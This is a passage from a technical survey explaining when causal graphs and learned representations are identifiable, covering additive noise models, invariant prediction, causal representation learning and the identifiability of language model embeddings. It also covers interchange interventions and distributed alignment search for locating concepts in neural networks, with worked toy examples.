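with N2 and N3 Gaussian. X2 and X3 are not Gaussian. But once we fix X1, the relation between them is linear and Gaussian, so the arrow from X2 to X3 can point either way. Peters and colleagues therefore require the two-variable condition to hold conditionally on other variables. They also require continuous, smooth functions that actually vary with each parent, and noise that can take any value. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) weakens the last requirement to noise whose possible values form one connected range. A convenient special case is Gaussian noise with functions that are non-linear in every parent, which always makes the graph identifiable.

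In practice, researchers fit a regression in each direction and check which one leaves residuals that are independent of the predictor. With many variables, this requires very large samples. A nearly linear relation with nearly Gaussian noise would also require a lot of data, because the reverse model almost fits. The theorem doesn't cover cases where the noise isn't additive or a hidden variable affects both X and Y.

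### Equal noise variances

Peters and Bühlmann showed that the graph and coefficients are identifiable even when everything is linear and Gaussian, if all the noise terms have the same variance and no coefficient is zero. In the example, both noise variances are 1 in the original model, but the reverse model has variances of 2 for Y and 0.5 for X, so only the original model meets the equal-variance assumption.

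With two variables, the theorem amounts to comparing variances. If both noise terms have variance σ² and Y = βX + N, then Y has variance (β² + 1)σ², which is greater than the variance of X, so the variable with the larger variance is the effect. The proof for larger graphs uses two variables whose arrow points in opposite directions in two competing graphs, and makes a similar comparison with their other parents held fixed. The theorem also covers unequal noise variances if we know their ratios in advance.

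One objection is that variances depend on units. Suppose someone records Y in units twice as large, which halves every value, and call the result Y′. The true model is now Y′ = 0.5X plus noise of variance 0.25, so its noise variances are 1 for X and 0.25 for Y′. The reverse model is X = Y′ plus noise of variance 0.5, and Y′ also has variance 0.5, so anyone who assumes equal variances will infer the wrong direction. Peters and colleagues accept that rescaling makes the theorem inapplicable in many cases.

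Peters and Bühlmann tested how much unequal variances matter. They simulated graphs of ten variables with 500 samples each, drawing the noise variances from the range 1 − a to 1 + a. Their method's performance declined slowly as a grew, but was never worse than that of a standard independence-based method, even at a = 0.9. They also compared the equal-variance model with one that allowed unequal variances, using a score that penalises extra parameters. The equal-variance model scored better every time at a = 0.1, 36% of the time at a = 0.3 and 1% of the time at a = 0.5. So researchers can often detect from the data that the assumption is false, but not in the case of Y′, because the wrong model fits perfectly and has equal variances.

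Peña (2018), in *Identifiability of Gaussian Structural Equation Models with Dependent Errors Having Equal Variances*, later extended the theorem to some models whose noise terms depend on each other, and added that researchers should judge the equal-variance assumption separately in each domain. *Identifiability of Gaussian Structural Equation Models with Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Error Variances* (2019) objects that Peters and Bühlmann supported their claims about unequal variances only with simulations, and proves identifiability for some models with unequal variances. The equal-variance assumption would be hard to defend for activations in a network, because we can rescale a unit and undo the change in the next layer's weights without affecting the output.

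### Invariance across environments

Another way to choose between causal structures that fit the data equally well is to collect data under more than one set of conditions, or *environments*. Suppose something raises the variance of X from 1 to 4 but leaves the equation Y = X + N unchanged. Y then has variance 5, and the covariance of X and Y is 4.

| | Variance of X is 1 | Variance of X is 4 |
|---|---|---|
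| Slope of Y on X | 1 | 1 |
| Residual variance of Y | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of X on Y | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Residual variance of X | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The regression of Y on its cause is the same in both environments, while the regression in the other direction changes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this into a procedure for finding the parents of a target variable Y:

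1. For every subset of the candidate variables, including the empty set, test whether the regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and the same residual distribution in every environment.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report the variables that appear in all the remaining subsets.

The example has two subsets to test. The empty set fails because the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5, and {X} passes, so the procedure returns X.

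If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α every variable reported is a parent of Y. This is because the true set of parents fails its test with probability at most α, and if it passes, any variable that appears in all the passing sets must be in it. Researchers don't need to know which variables the change of environment acted on, but it must not have acted on Y itself. There must also be no hidden variable that affects both Y and its parents, although Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen extend the method to some of these cases.

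The guarantee doesn't promise that the procedure will find every parent, or any. With only one environment, the empty set always passes and the procedure reports nothing. New environments can only add to the set of identifiable parents. In linear Gaussian models, one way to identify all of them is to intervene separately on every variable except Y, each time setting it to a value other than its usual mean. The last condition matters. Let

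Y = X2 + X3 + noise,  X3 = −X2 + noise,

where the noise in X3 has the same distribution as X2. If we set X2 to 0 in one experiment and X3 to 0 in another, Y has the same distribution in both experiments as it had before. The empty set passes, and we learn nothing about Y's two parents.

Simulations show the drawback of this caution. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen compared methods on 100 kinds of linear model, with 1,000 data sets for each. Their procedure kept its rate of false discoveries within the intended 5%, while every other method's rate reached 40% or more in some cases. But it was the best at recovering the exact set of parents in only 23 of the 100 settings. The method based on non-Gaussian noise was best in 54, even though no theorem justified using it on data from interventions.

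Sometimes the procedure also fails safely when its assumptions are false. If the second environment changes the noise in Y instead of the variance of X, both subsets fail and the procedure returns nothing. In other cases a wrong subset may pass, but under some further assumptions the procedure will still return only direct or indirect causes of Y.

### Which actions count as interventions

The invariance result assumes that nobody has intervened on Y. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that the natural way to check this is circular. In their example, X and Y have the same Gaussian distribution as above. One person believes that X causes Y and predicts that setting Y to 5 will leave X unchanged. A second person does something that makes Y equal 5, but X changes as well. The first replies that the second must have intervened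 on X too.

If an action counts as setting Y only when it leaves the distribution of X unchanged, the prediction that setting Y won't change that distribution is true by definition, and would be even if Y caused X. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this reading, no action could refute a causal model that gets the observational distribution right. This challenges the common assumption, which they also find in Peters's work, that experiments can falsify such models. They then prove that no reading of "intervention" avoids this circularity while meeting four reasonable-looking conditions, and they describe five readings that avoid it by giving up some of the conditions.

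Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen had already said that researchers can often check whether an intervention acted on the target. In their yeast data, the experimenters knew which gene they had deleted. That answer is reasonable when we can describe the action without mentioning its effects, but it works less well for abstract variables. Peters and colleagues say most people would agree on how to randomise a medical treatment but not on how to randomise a person's tolerance, since it's unclear whether other parts of the personality should change with it.

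### Known arrows and unknown variables

Most of the difficulties in this section don't arise for a trained network. Researchers know the direction of the arrows between units, and they set a unit by writing a number into memory, an action they can describe without mentioning its effects.

Researchers studying a neural network also have its equations, which even perfect experiments on an ordinary system may not reveal. Peters and colleagues give two models in which X1 and X2 are fair coin flips and a hidden noise term N3 is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. In both models, if the coins differ, X3 copies X2 when N3 is 0 and X1 otherwise. If the coins agree, X3 is N3 in one model and 2 − N3 in the other. The models give the same distribution under every intervention, but they can differ on what would have happened in a particular case. If we observe X1 = 1, X2 = 0 and X3 = 0, then N3 was 0.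 Had X1 been 0, X3 would have been 0 in the first model and 2 in the second. With a network, researchers can settle such a question by rerunning the computation with the changed value.

But all these theorems take the variables as given and use data to find the arrows. In a network, we know the arrows once we choose the variables, but which variables to choose is an open question. Network 1 and Network 2 are the same network in different coordinates, and their graphs differ even though both are correct. In the first, a and b point to h1, c points to h2, and both hidden units point to y, which makes five arrows. In the second, all three inputs point to both g1 and g2, but only g1 points to y, which makes seven.

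Invariant prediction doesn't settle the choice either. Suppose we run the network in two environments. In the first, all eight inputs are equally likely. In the second, a and c are each 1 with probability 0.9, while b is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. In Network 2, the slope of y on g2 moves from 1/3 to about 0.58, while the slope of y on g1 stays at 1. Only the sets that contain g1 pass, so the procedure returns g1 and correctly leaves out the idle unit g2, without any interventions on units. In Network 1, neither h1 nor h2 passes alone, because the average of the one left out changes between environments, so the procedure correctly returns both. It finds the causes of y in whichever coordinates we give it, but it can't show that h1 is a better variable than g1.

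Joshi and colleagues make a related distinction between a network's activations and its *representations*, which are the activations mapped into new coordinates. Identifying the map requires its own assumptions, which may be as strong as those needed to identify a graph. Variation in the data also matters, because we can't test whether a network handles sentiment separately from topic if the two always change together.

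The circularity problem recurs when the variable is a concept. Writing 3 into g1 and 1 into g2 is a well-defined action, but it counts as setting S to 2 only if we have already decided that S is (g1 + g2)/2. If a researcher accepts an action as an intervention on S only when the output matches the algorithm's prediction, the algorithm can't fail the test. Choosing the coordinates first and then testing them on new interventions avoids this, but other coordinates might have passed the same test.

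## Theorems on when a representation determines its concepts

Theorems about causal graphs start from a list of variables, which researchers often don't have. For example, a camera records only pixels, so a researcher who wants to reason about the positions and colours of objects must first recover them from the pixels. *Causal representation learning* studies when this is possible. It usually assumes that hidden *factors*, which may cause one another, produce the observations through an unknown *mixing function*. The aim is to learn an *encoder*, a function that maps the observations back to the factors. In a trained network, the observations may be activations, and the factors would be the concepts behind them.

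### Why observations alone are not enough

Let z1 and z2 be independent standard Gaussians. Their joint density depends only on z1² + z2², the squared distance from the origin, so rotating the plane doesn't change it. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

w1 = (z1 − z2)/√2,  w2 = (z1 + z2)/√2,

and w1 and w2 are again independent standard Gaussians. If one encoder returns z1 and z2, another can return w1 and w2 and fit the observations equally well, because its mixing function can begin by undoing the rotation. More data of the same kind will never favour either encoder. But the choice matters for interventions. Raising w1 by 1 and holding w2 fixed raises z1 by 0.71 and lowers z2 by 0.71, so anyone who took w1 for a single factor would be changing two.

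If the mixing is linear, *independent component analysis* recovers independent factors up to their order and scale, as long as at most one of them is Gaussian.

Non-linear mixing brings the problem back, because we can stretch each continuous factor until it is Gaussian, rotate the results together, and reverse the stretching. Suppose z1 and z2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The point (0.84, 0.50) stretches to (1, 0), rotates to (0.71, 0.71) and returns as (0.76, 0.76). The new coordinates are also independent and uniform, yet each depends on both factors. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that non-linear independent component analysis has no unique solution without further assumptions. Locatello and colleagues proved a related result in 2019 for methods that try to learn one coordinate per factor from unlabelled data.

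*Sparse autoencoders* learn to rebuild a network's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Joshi and colleagues conclude that even if people can interpret these features, they may not be the only such set. High scores from automated explanations of the features don't rule this out, since Heap and colleagues found that such scores can be high even on random structure.

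### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

Researchers have found many kinds of extra evidence that restore some identifiability. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) write that each method addresses its own carefully crafted setting, and that these settings lead to different types of identifiability.

One kind of evidence is an *auxiliary variable*, such as the time or the environment, which is observed alongside the data and changes the distributions of the factors. Suppose z1 and z2 both have variance 1 in one environment, and z2 has variance 4 in another. In the second environment, the covariance of w1 and w2 is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are no longer independent and we can reject them. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees remain, and these just swap the factors or change their signs. Non-linear mixing leaves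 many more alternatives to exclude, so theorems for that case require the auxiliary variable to change the distributions in more ways.

This argument needs factors that are independent within each environment, so it doesn't apply when one factor causes another. Interventions on the factors can help in that case. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) considers two factors with an unknown graph and an unknown non-linear mixing function. The data include one *perfect intervention* on each factor, which replaces the factor's equation with a new random distribution that doesn't depend on the factor's usual causes. Under some further conditions, the graph and the factors are identifiable up to their order and an invertible change of scale for each factor. Interventional data can't identify them more precisely without more direct supervision.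 This seems right, because we couldn't tell from such data whether a temperature was in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

The data also don't determine which factor is which. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) studies the easier problem in which researchers already know the causal graph. Even then, if they don't know which factors the experiments acted on, models that fit equally well may assign the same experiment to entirely different factors.

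The number of interventions needed can also depend on what they do to their targets. For linear mixing and n factors, an earlier result shows that 2⌈log₂ n⌉ interventions can be enough if each sets several factors to constants and if, for every ordered pair of factors, some intervention acts on the first but not the second. For 1,000 factors, that is 20 interventions. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) proves that the same number may not be enough if the interventions give the factors new random values instead of constants.

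We can see why with two Gaussian factors, where z1 causes z2 and each experiment acts on one of them. If an experiment sets z1 to a constant, only z2 varies, so the observations fall on a line whose direction shows how z2 affects them. Setting z2 to a constant shows the same for z1. If the experiments set the factors to random values instead, the one on z2 makes the two factors independent Gaussians, and once we rescale them to equal variance, we can't detect a rotation. In the experiment on z1, a rotation gives another pair of Gaussians, and a linear model where the first causes the second can fit any such pair. Without data from before the interventions, every rotation therefore fits both experiments.

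Factors can also be separated using paired samples. *Sparse shift autoencoders*, which Joshi and three colleagues introduced in 2025, learn from pairs of inputs that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the pairs vary enough, the method identifies the concepts that change, up to order and scale. For example, if some pairs of sentences differ only in sentiment and others only in topic, the differences between their activations point in two directions. The method will return a mixture if sentiment and topic always change together.

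### Identifying a model only up to an abstraction

If the evidence can't separate two factors, it may still determine a coarser model that treats them as one variable. Brehmer and colleagues proved in 2022 that paired observations from before and after random, unknown interventions can identify a hidden causal model, provided that each factor can be intervened on individually. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, call this assumption highly restrictive. They allow interventions on arbitrary subsets of the factors, and calculate from the list of possible interventions how much of the model is identifiable. The identifiable part is an abstraction that combines factors the interventions can't distinguish into a single higher-level variable. For example, if an object's height and width only ever change together but its colour can change alone, the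 data may support a model of size and colour but not one that separates height from width.

In Beckers and Halpern's definitions, a researcher chooses the high-level variables and then checks whether they form a valid abstraction. Here the available interventions determine how detailed the high-level variables can be. To claim that a network has separate variables for two concepts, a researcher would need evidence that can distinguish them. Without that evidence, the safer claim is about the two concepts jointly.

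*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) also tries to recover the high-level model from data, but assumes that the low-level variables affect one another only through a smaller number of hidden factors. If we know how the variables determine the factors and how the factors affect the variables, we can compose these two steps into a model of the factors alone, which is a causal abstraction of the low-level model. When we don't know these steps, the method tries to factorise a yes-or-no table of influences between low-level variables into two smaller tables, one showing which variables influence each factor and the other showing which variables each factor influences. Under certain assumptions this recovers the factors, and under further assumptions the whole high-level model, up to simple reparameterisations.

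### Predicting the effects of new interventions

A representation can be useful even if it mixes the factors. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, a paper that Jonas Peters co-wrote, show this for the problem of predicting what an action will do at a strength that nobody has tried. Their model is

Z = MA + V,  X = m(Z),  Y = ℓ(Z) + U.

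A is a set of known actions, Z the hidden factors, X the observed features and Y the outcome. M is an unknown matrix, m is the mixing function, and ℓ is a function that may be non-linear. V and U are noise terms that may depend on each other but not on A. Fitting Y directly to A isn't enough, because two such models can agree at every tested value of A and disagree elsewhere.

The linear effect of A on Z makes the factors identifiable up to an *affine map*, a linear map plus a constant. The encoder has to be invertible on the observed features, and its average output for a given A has to be an affine function of A. The second condition excludes non-linear distortions. For example, if Z = A + V, where V is a standard Gaussian, an encoder that returns 2Z + 1 is allowed because its average output is 2A + 1, but one that returns Z³ isn't, because its average output is A³ + 3A. The theorem also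 needs smoothness conditions, at least as many actions as factors, actions that cover a continuous range, and noise V that can take any value.

The last condition makes extrapolation possible. If the tested values of A lie between −1 and 1, Z is still sometimes near 3, because V is sometimes large. So the data contain information about ℓ at values of Z that would be typical if A were 3. The method uses it in four steps:

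1. Train an encoder, with a penalty if its average output isn't a linear function of A plus a constant.
2. Regress the encoder's output on A and keep the residuals, which stand in for V.
3. Fit Y as a function of the encoder's output plus a function of the residuals. The second function accounts for any dependence between V and U.
4. For a new value of A, predict the encoder's output, add each residual in turn, apply the first function from step 3 and average the results, with a correction for the constant.

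An affine change to the factors doesn't matter here, because the function in step 3 can absorb it.

In simulations with ten features and two or four factors, a linear regression on the learned representation recovered the true factors almost perfectly once the actions had a strong enough effect. Two standard autoencoders did much worse. Saengkyongam and colleagues also trained the full method on actions between −1 and 1 and tested it on actions between −3 and −1. Its error was much lower than that of a neural network that predicted Y from A, and about the same as that of a version given the true factors. These data came from models that met the linearity assumption, so the results don't show how often the assumption holds elsewhere.

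Identification up to an affine map would treat Network 1 and Network 2 as equivalent, so it would not determine which of their units is a concept. Saengkyongam and colleagues don't need to determine this, because they consider only interventions on A. They regard direct interventions on hidden factors as inherently ill-defined. Restricting interventions to A also avoids the circularity problem.

### Language models with the same predictions

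For language models, identifiability theorems can start from the predictions themselves, without assuming that hidden factors produced the text. A language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, write the probability of token y after text x as

p(y | x) = exp(e(x) · u(y)) / (sum of exp(e(x) · u(y′)) over all tokens y′).

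The *embedding* e(x) is the vector the model computes from the text x, and the *unembedding* u(y) is a vector for the token y. If two models give the same probabilities for every text, how similar must their embeddings be?

Two models can have the same products of embeddings and unembeddings without having the same vectors, because doubling every embedding and halving every unembedding leaves the products unchanged. More generally, we can apply any invertible matrix to the embeddings and a matching matrix to the unembeddings. Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021 that the two models' vectors can differ only in this way if they have the same number of dimensions and the models meet a *diversity condition*, which requires that the embeddings span the whole space and that the differences between unembeddings do too.

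Without diversity, models with identical predictions can differ much more. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates but the unembeddings of different tokens differ only in the first. The second coordinate of the embedding then has no effect on the predictions, like the idle unit g2 in Network 2. One model could encode the language of the text in that coordinate, while another with identical predictions encoded nothing of interest there. A probe for language on that coordinate would succeed on the first model and fail on the second. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their embeddings that affect the predictions, with a matching map for the unembeddings. This holds even if one model's vectors have more coordinates than the other's.

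The theorem helps determine which linear properties the two models must share. A model has *relational linearity* for a question such as "Is the text written in English?" if, in the directions relevant to the answer, the embedding of a text followed by the question is an affine function of the embedding of the text alone. A linear probe on the text's embedding can then give the relative probabilities that the model would assign to "yes" and "no" after the question. If this property involves only the parts of the vectors that affect predictions, either every model with the same predictions has it or none does.

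The guarantee is weaker for parallel differences between vectors. In many models, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Models with the same predictions must share such a pattern only within the part of the space that affects predictions. Yet researchers regularly see it in plots of the full vectors, where large distortions outside that part would hide it, so the theorem doesn't fully explain why linear patterns are so common. Marconato and colleagues suggest that real models may happen to meet the diversity condition, or that the training method or architecture may favour some of the equivalent models.

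The theorem also requires exactly equal predictions and a shared vocabulary, whereas separately trained models at best approximate the same distribution. It covers only the final embedding, so it gives no guarantee about the middle layers, where researchers often look for concepts. A linear map can change angles, so two concepts may lie along perpendicular directions in one model but not in another that makes the same predictions.

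### Coordinate changes that preserve every abstraction

If evidence determines a representation only up to some class of coordinate changes, a causal claim about it should hold under every change in that class. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) identifies which changes preserve such claims for constructive abstractions, where each concept has a separate group of low-level variables.

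Some theorems concern *block-identifiability*, which means that the evidence determines groups of coordinates, or *blocks*, but not the coordinates within them. For example, *additive decoders* rebuild an observation by adding a separate contribution from each block. Under suitable assumptions, these blocks are identifiable up to their order and any invertible change inside each one. Blocks also suit concepts that need more than one coordinate. Sparse autoencoders can split a concept across several features, and a method that learns groups of directions in vision models typically finds concepts with two to four dimensions.

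The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The low-level and high-level models are deterministic.
- The blocks are fixed, and each belongs to one concept.
- The high-level model is already an exact constructive abstraction of the low-level one.
- Every intervention sets one or more complete blocks to fixed values, or does nothing.

A coordinate change then preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks if and only if it consists of an invertible change within each block followed by a *compatible permutation*. Such a permutation moves each coordinate to a position that allows the same values. It may scatter a block's coordinates, as long as we update which coordinates belong to each concept.

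If the change does not mix the blocks, we can still read a concept afterwards by collecting its block's coordinates from their new positions, undoing the change within the block and applying the old rule. Fixing the block's values before the change corresponds to fixing the values of its new coordinates afterwards. To prove the converse, we use the abstraction in which each concept is the full value of its block. If this abstraction survives the change, we can compute each old block from one new group of coordinates. The whole change is invertible, so each of these computations must be invertible too, and therefore the change did not mix the blocks.

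Network 1 and Network 2 illustrate the limit. If h1 and h2 are separate blocks for S and C, the change to g1 and g2 mixes them, and no ordinary intervention on g1 and g2 can set S while leaving C free. The same change causes no problem if h1 and h2 form a single block, because the mixing happens only within that block.

Zaghw and colleagues give an example with two binary variables, x1 and x2, each standing for its own concept. The coordinate change is

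(x1, x2) → (x1 XOR x2, x2),

where XOR is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they agree. Call the new coordinates y1 and y2. We recover the first concept as y1 XOR y2 and the second as y2, so both need y2 and they have no separate groups. Interventions change as well. Setting x1 to 0 becomes "copy y2 into y1", which doesn't set y1 to a fixed value. The abstraction is still exact if we allow this copying operation as an intervention, but it is no longer constructive.

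A change outside the safe class must break at least one abstraction, though it may spare a particular one. Take four binary variables, with blocks {x1, x2} and {x3, x4}, and let the concepts be x1 XOR x2 and x3 XOR x4. The change

(x1, x2, x3, x4) → (x1 XOR x3, x2 XOR x3, x3, x4)

mixes the blocks, but x3 enters the first two coordinates and cancels when we combine them. For example, (1, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), and the first concept is 1 either way. Zaghw and colleagues count this abstraction as preserved. That is true of how we read the concepts, but less clearly true of the interventions. Setting x1 to 1 and x2 to 0 now sets the first two coordinates to values that depend on the third, which is the same fault as in the two-variable example. However, setting those two coordinates directly to 1 and 0 would still give the first concept the value 1.

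### Moving an intervention between trained models

Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a small synthetic experiment. They drew four numbers, s1, u1, s2 and u2, uniformly between −1 and 1. From each pair (s, u) they formed the five terms s, u, s², su and u², and mixed all ten terms linearly into a ten-number observation. The concepts were s1 and s2, while u1 and u2 were details the high-level model was meant to omit. They trained one reference autoencoder and ten others, each with two blocks of two coordinates.

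The researchers measured error as the squared error divided by the total variation in the observations, so always guessing the average would score 1. The reference model rebuilt new observations with an error of 0.0073. Four of the other ten models met the limit of 0.01, with errors of about 0.008. The researchers excluded the remaining six, which had errors of about 0.1.

They used labelled examples to find which block of the reference model held each concept. To change s1, they moved its block to the nearest point with the desired value and left the other block unchanged. They then used a fitted affine map to translate the edited block into each of the four other models, decoded it, and compared the output with the observation the true process would have produced.

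| | Error in rebuilding observations | Error after changing s1 | Error after changing s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.0073 | 0.0074 | 0.0074 |
| Four other models | 0.0078–0.0079 | 0.0093–0.0119 | 0.0103–0.0110 |

Each figure for an edit comes from 5,000 cases. The edits add little to the error that the models already make in rebuilding observations, so the interventions carried over well. But the design of the autoencoders matched the process that produced the data, and the selection removed most of the models. Six failures out of ten show that training can fall far short of the perfect fit that identifiability theorems usually assume.

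The nearest-point rule is a choice that doesn't follow from the theorem. Many settings of a block give the same value of s1 but differ in u1, and the high-level model treats them as the same intervention. This causes no trouble if they have the same effects on everything the high-level model includes. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls this requirement the *abstract invariance condition*. Total cholesterol violates it because one type of cholesterol raises the rate of heart disease and another lowers it.

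Xia and Bareinboim's main example has two cheap insurance plans. The insurer has a 90% chance of approving a claim under one and a 10% chance under the other, so the effect of "a cheap plan" is ambiguous. They resolve this by treating a high-level intervention as a random choice among the low-level ones. At a company where 80% of the cheap plans are the one with the higher approval rate, the overall approval rate for cheap plans is 74%. At a company where only 20% are, it is 26%. A concept in a network may likewise have a definite average effect that depends on how often each underlying pattern of activations occurs.

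### Factors of the data and variables of the network

Most of these theorems assume that true factors generated the data. Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers who study a network have no true concept labels to recover, and suggest asking which distinctions particular interactions can reveal. For example, two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same, and only a magnet separates them. Zaghw and colleagues distinguish the factors that generated a network's inputs from the concepts in the high-level model, and don't assume that the two coincide.

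A network needn't keep the factors of its data. The inputs to Network 1 come from three factors, a, b and c, but its hidden units hold only a + b and c. The inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so no encoder can recover a from the hidden units, however much data we collect. The theorems about hidden factors don't apply here, because they require different settings of the factors to give different observations. A language model may also discard part of what produced its text, or combine several factors into a quantity people have no word for.

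Even recovering a factor perfectly wouldn't show that the network uses it. In the adder that Geiger, Lu and colleagues constructed, for example, an encoder could return the unit that holds the third integer, even though the network doesn't use that unit.

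## Experiments that exchange activations between inputs

To test whether a component carries a concept, researchers can replace its activations on one input with those from another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This is called an *interchange intervention*, or activation patching. The network runs on a *base* input, and a *source* input supplies the new activations. To set S to 2, researchers can copy activations that the network produced on an input where S was 2, so they don't have to decide which activations should mean "S = 2".

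### An exchange in Network 2

Network 2 computes g1 = a + b + c and g2 = a + b − c, and outputs g1. Suppose we want to find the component that carries S = a + b. We take (1, 0, 1) as the base and (1, 1, 0) as the source.

1. Run the algorithm on the source, which gives S = 2.
2. Run the algorithm on the base with S set to 2. C is still 1, so the prediction is y = 3.
3. Run the network on both inputs. The hidden values (g1, g2) are (2, 0) on the base and (2, 2) on the source.
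4. Run the network on the base again with one component copied from the source, and compare the output with 3.

Copying g1 replaces a 2 with a 2, so the output stays at 2. Copying g2, or both units, changes the hidden values to (2, 2), but the output is still 2, so no exchange of whole units gives 3.

We can instead copy the part of the hidden values that lies along the direction (1, 1). To do this, we split each pair of values into a part along (1, 1) and a part along (1, −1):

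base: (2, 0) = (1, 1) + (1, −1)
source: (2, 2) = (2, 2) + (0, 0)

Taking the first part from the source and the second from the base gives (2, 2) + (1, −1) = (3, 1). The output is now 3, as predicted. The input (1, 1, 1) also produces the hidden values (3, 1), so the exchange has created a state that occurs in normal operation. The network therefore encodes S along a direction rather than in a single unit.

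One successful exchange is weak evidence, so researchers try many pairs of inputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of exchanges after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Network 2 has eight possible inputs, which make 64 ordered pairs of base and source.

| Component copied | Correct on all 64 pairs | Correct on the 40 pairs where S differs |
|---|---|---|
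| g1 | 32 | 20 |
| g2 | 24 | 0 |
| Both units | 32 | 20 |
| Direction (1, 1) | 64 | 40 |

The idle unit g2 has an IIA of 37.5%, even though it has no effect on the output. All its successes come from pairs where the base and source have the same S, so the algorithm predicts no change. An IIA therefore means little without a baseline or a separate count of the exchanges that should change the output.

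Exchanges also give more information than scores of how much each unit contributes to the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues describe a network that adds four numbers using one unit for the sum of the first two and another for the sum of the last two. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both units hold 7, and integrated gradients, a standard method for measuring contributions, gives each a score of 7. An exchange with the source input (1, 1, 5, 2) distinguishes them, because copying the first unit's value changes the output from 14 to 9, while copying the second's leaves it at 14.

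### Early tests on natural language inference

In 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied interchange interventions to natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from templates that combined negation, modifiers and quantifiers such as "every" and "no". An algorithm computed the correct answers by finding the relation between the two nouns, then between the two noun phrases, and so on up to the whole sentences.

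On the hardest version of the task, a classifier built on the language model BERT answered 88.5% of test questions correctly, compared with 46.3% for a simpler recurrent network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether BERT succeeded because it computed the same relations between phrases as the algorithm.

Suppose the base input compares "some baker eats some stale bread" with "some baker eats some bread". The first object is more specific than the second, so the first sentence entails the second. In the source input, the second object is more specific. If we copy that relation into the base, the algorithm's answer changes from "entails" to "neither". If some part of BERT carries the relation, copying that part's activations from the source into the base should change BERT's answer in the same way.

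The researchers tested 14 relations separately. For each relation, they tried a range of locations, each being the whole vector of activations for one token in one layer. They took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and exchanged activations between all one million ordered pairs. They then looked for the largest set of examples within which every exchange gave the predicted answer in both directions. To rule out trivial sets, they required that at least one exchange change the algorithm's answer.

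For almost every relation, BERT had such a set containing a substantial share of the examples, while the recurrent network's sets were much smaller. Exchanges also singled out locations much better than probes did. For the relation between the objects, probes succeeded at nearly every location tested and exchanges at only a few. Exchanges worked best in the fourth layer, at the token for the adjective before the first sentence's object.

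But these sets don't let us predict where the algorithm will work on new examples, because the researchers found them by looking at which exchanges succeeded. The experiment also doesn't show that a network would learn the relations between phrases from whole sentences alone. BERT had learned from extra examples that labelled the relation between each pair of phrases, and without them its test accuracy fell to 54.5%.

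### Learning the directions

Copying whole vectors can't separate two concepts that share the same units. Trying every set of units doesn't solve this and quickly becomes impractical. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab describe using probes and contribution scores to narrow the search, but these methods can miss the right component.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher first chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of dimensions, k, for each concept. DAS then learns an *orthogonal map* R, which rotates or reflects the activations without stretching them. The first k rotated coordinates belong to the first concept, the next k to the second, and so on. An exchange copies a concept's coordinates from the source and then applies the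 inverse of R, as with the map ρ in Lorenz and Tull's definition.

DAS learns R by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts it to reduce a *loss*. The loss compares the network's output after each exchange with the algorithm's prediction:

loss = sum over pairs of −log(probability the network gives to the predicted answer).

The network's weights and the algorithm stay the same throughout, and only R changes.

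In Network 2, we can describe each candidate direction by its angle from the g1 axis. The output is a number, so squared error is a suitable loss. The average loss over the 64 pairs is 0.5 at 0 degrees, where the exchange copies g1. It falls to about 0.08 at 30 degrees and to zero at 45 degrees, which is the direction (1, 1). Gradient descent can follow this slope without trying every angle.

After training, the researcher should fix R and measure IIA on new pairs, because a large map might fit the training pairs by chance. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the general approach "what-then-where", because the researcher specifies the algorithm first and then searches for its location. DAS can also use other invertible maps. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a general version with one subspace for each concept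 and another for activity that doesn't affect the output.

### The original DAS experiments

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects, (w, x) and (y, z). It outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the results. For example, the output for (A, A, B, C) is "false" because only the first pair matches. If we copy the first relation from (D, E, F, F), where the first pair doesn't match, the algorithm's output becomes "true".

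The second network was a BERT model that predicted whether one sentence entails another when they differ by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. Its hypothesised algorithm used whether the first word entails the second and whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. Both networks answered every test question correctly.

The researchers also tested simpler algorithms. They then trained a second rotation within the subspace that DAS had found for a relation, to see whether that subspace separately encoded the identity of one of the items being compared. The table gives the best IIA for each hypothesis.

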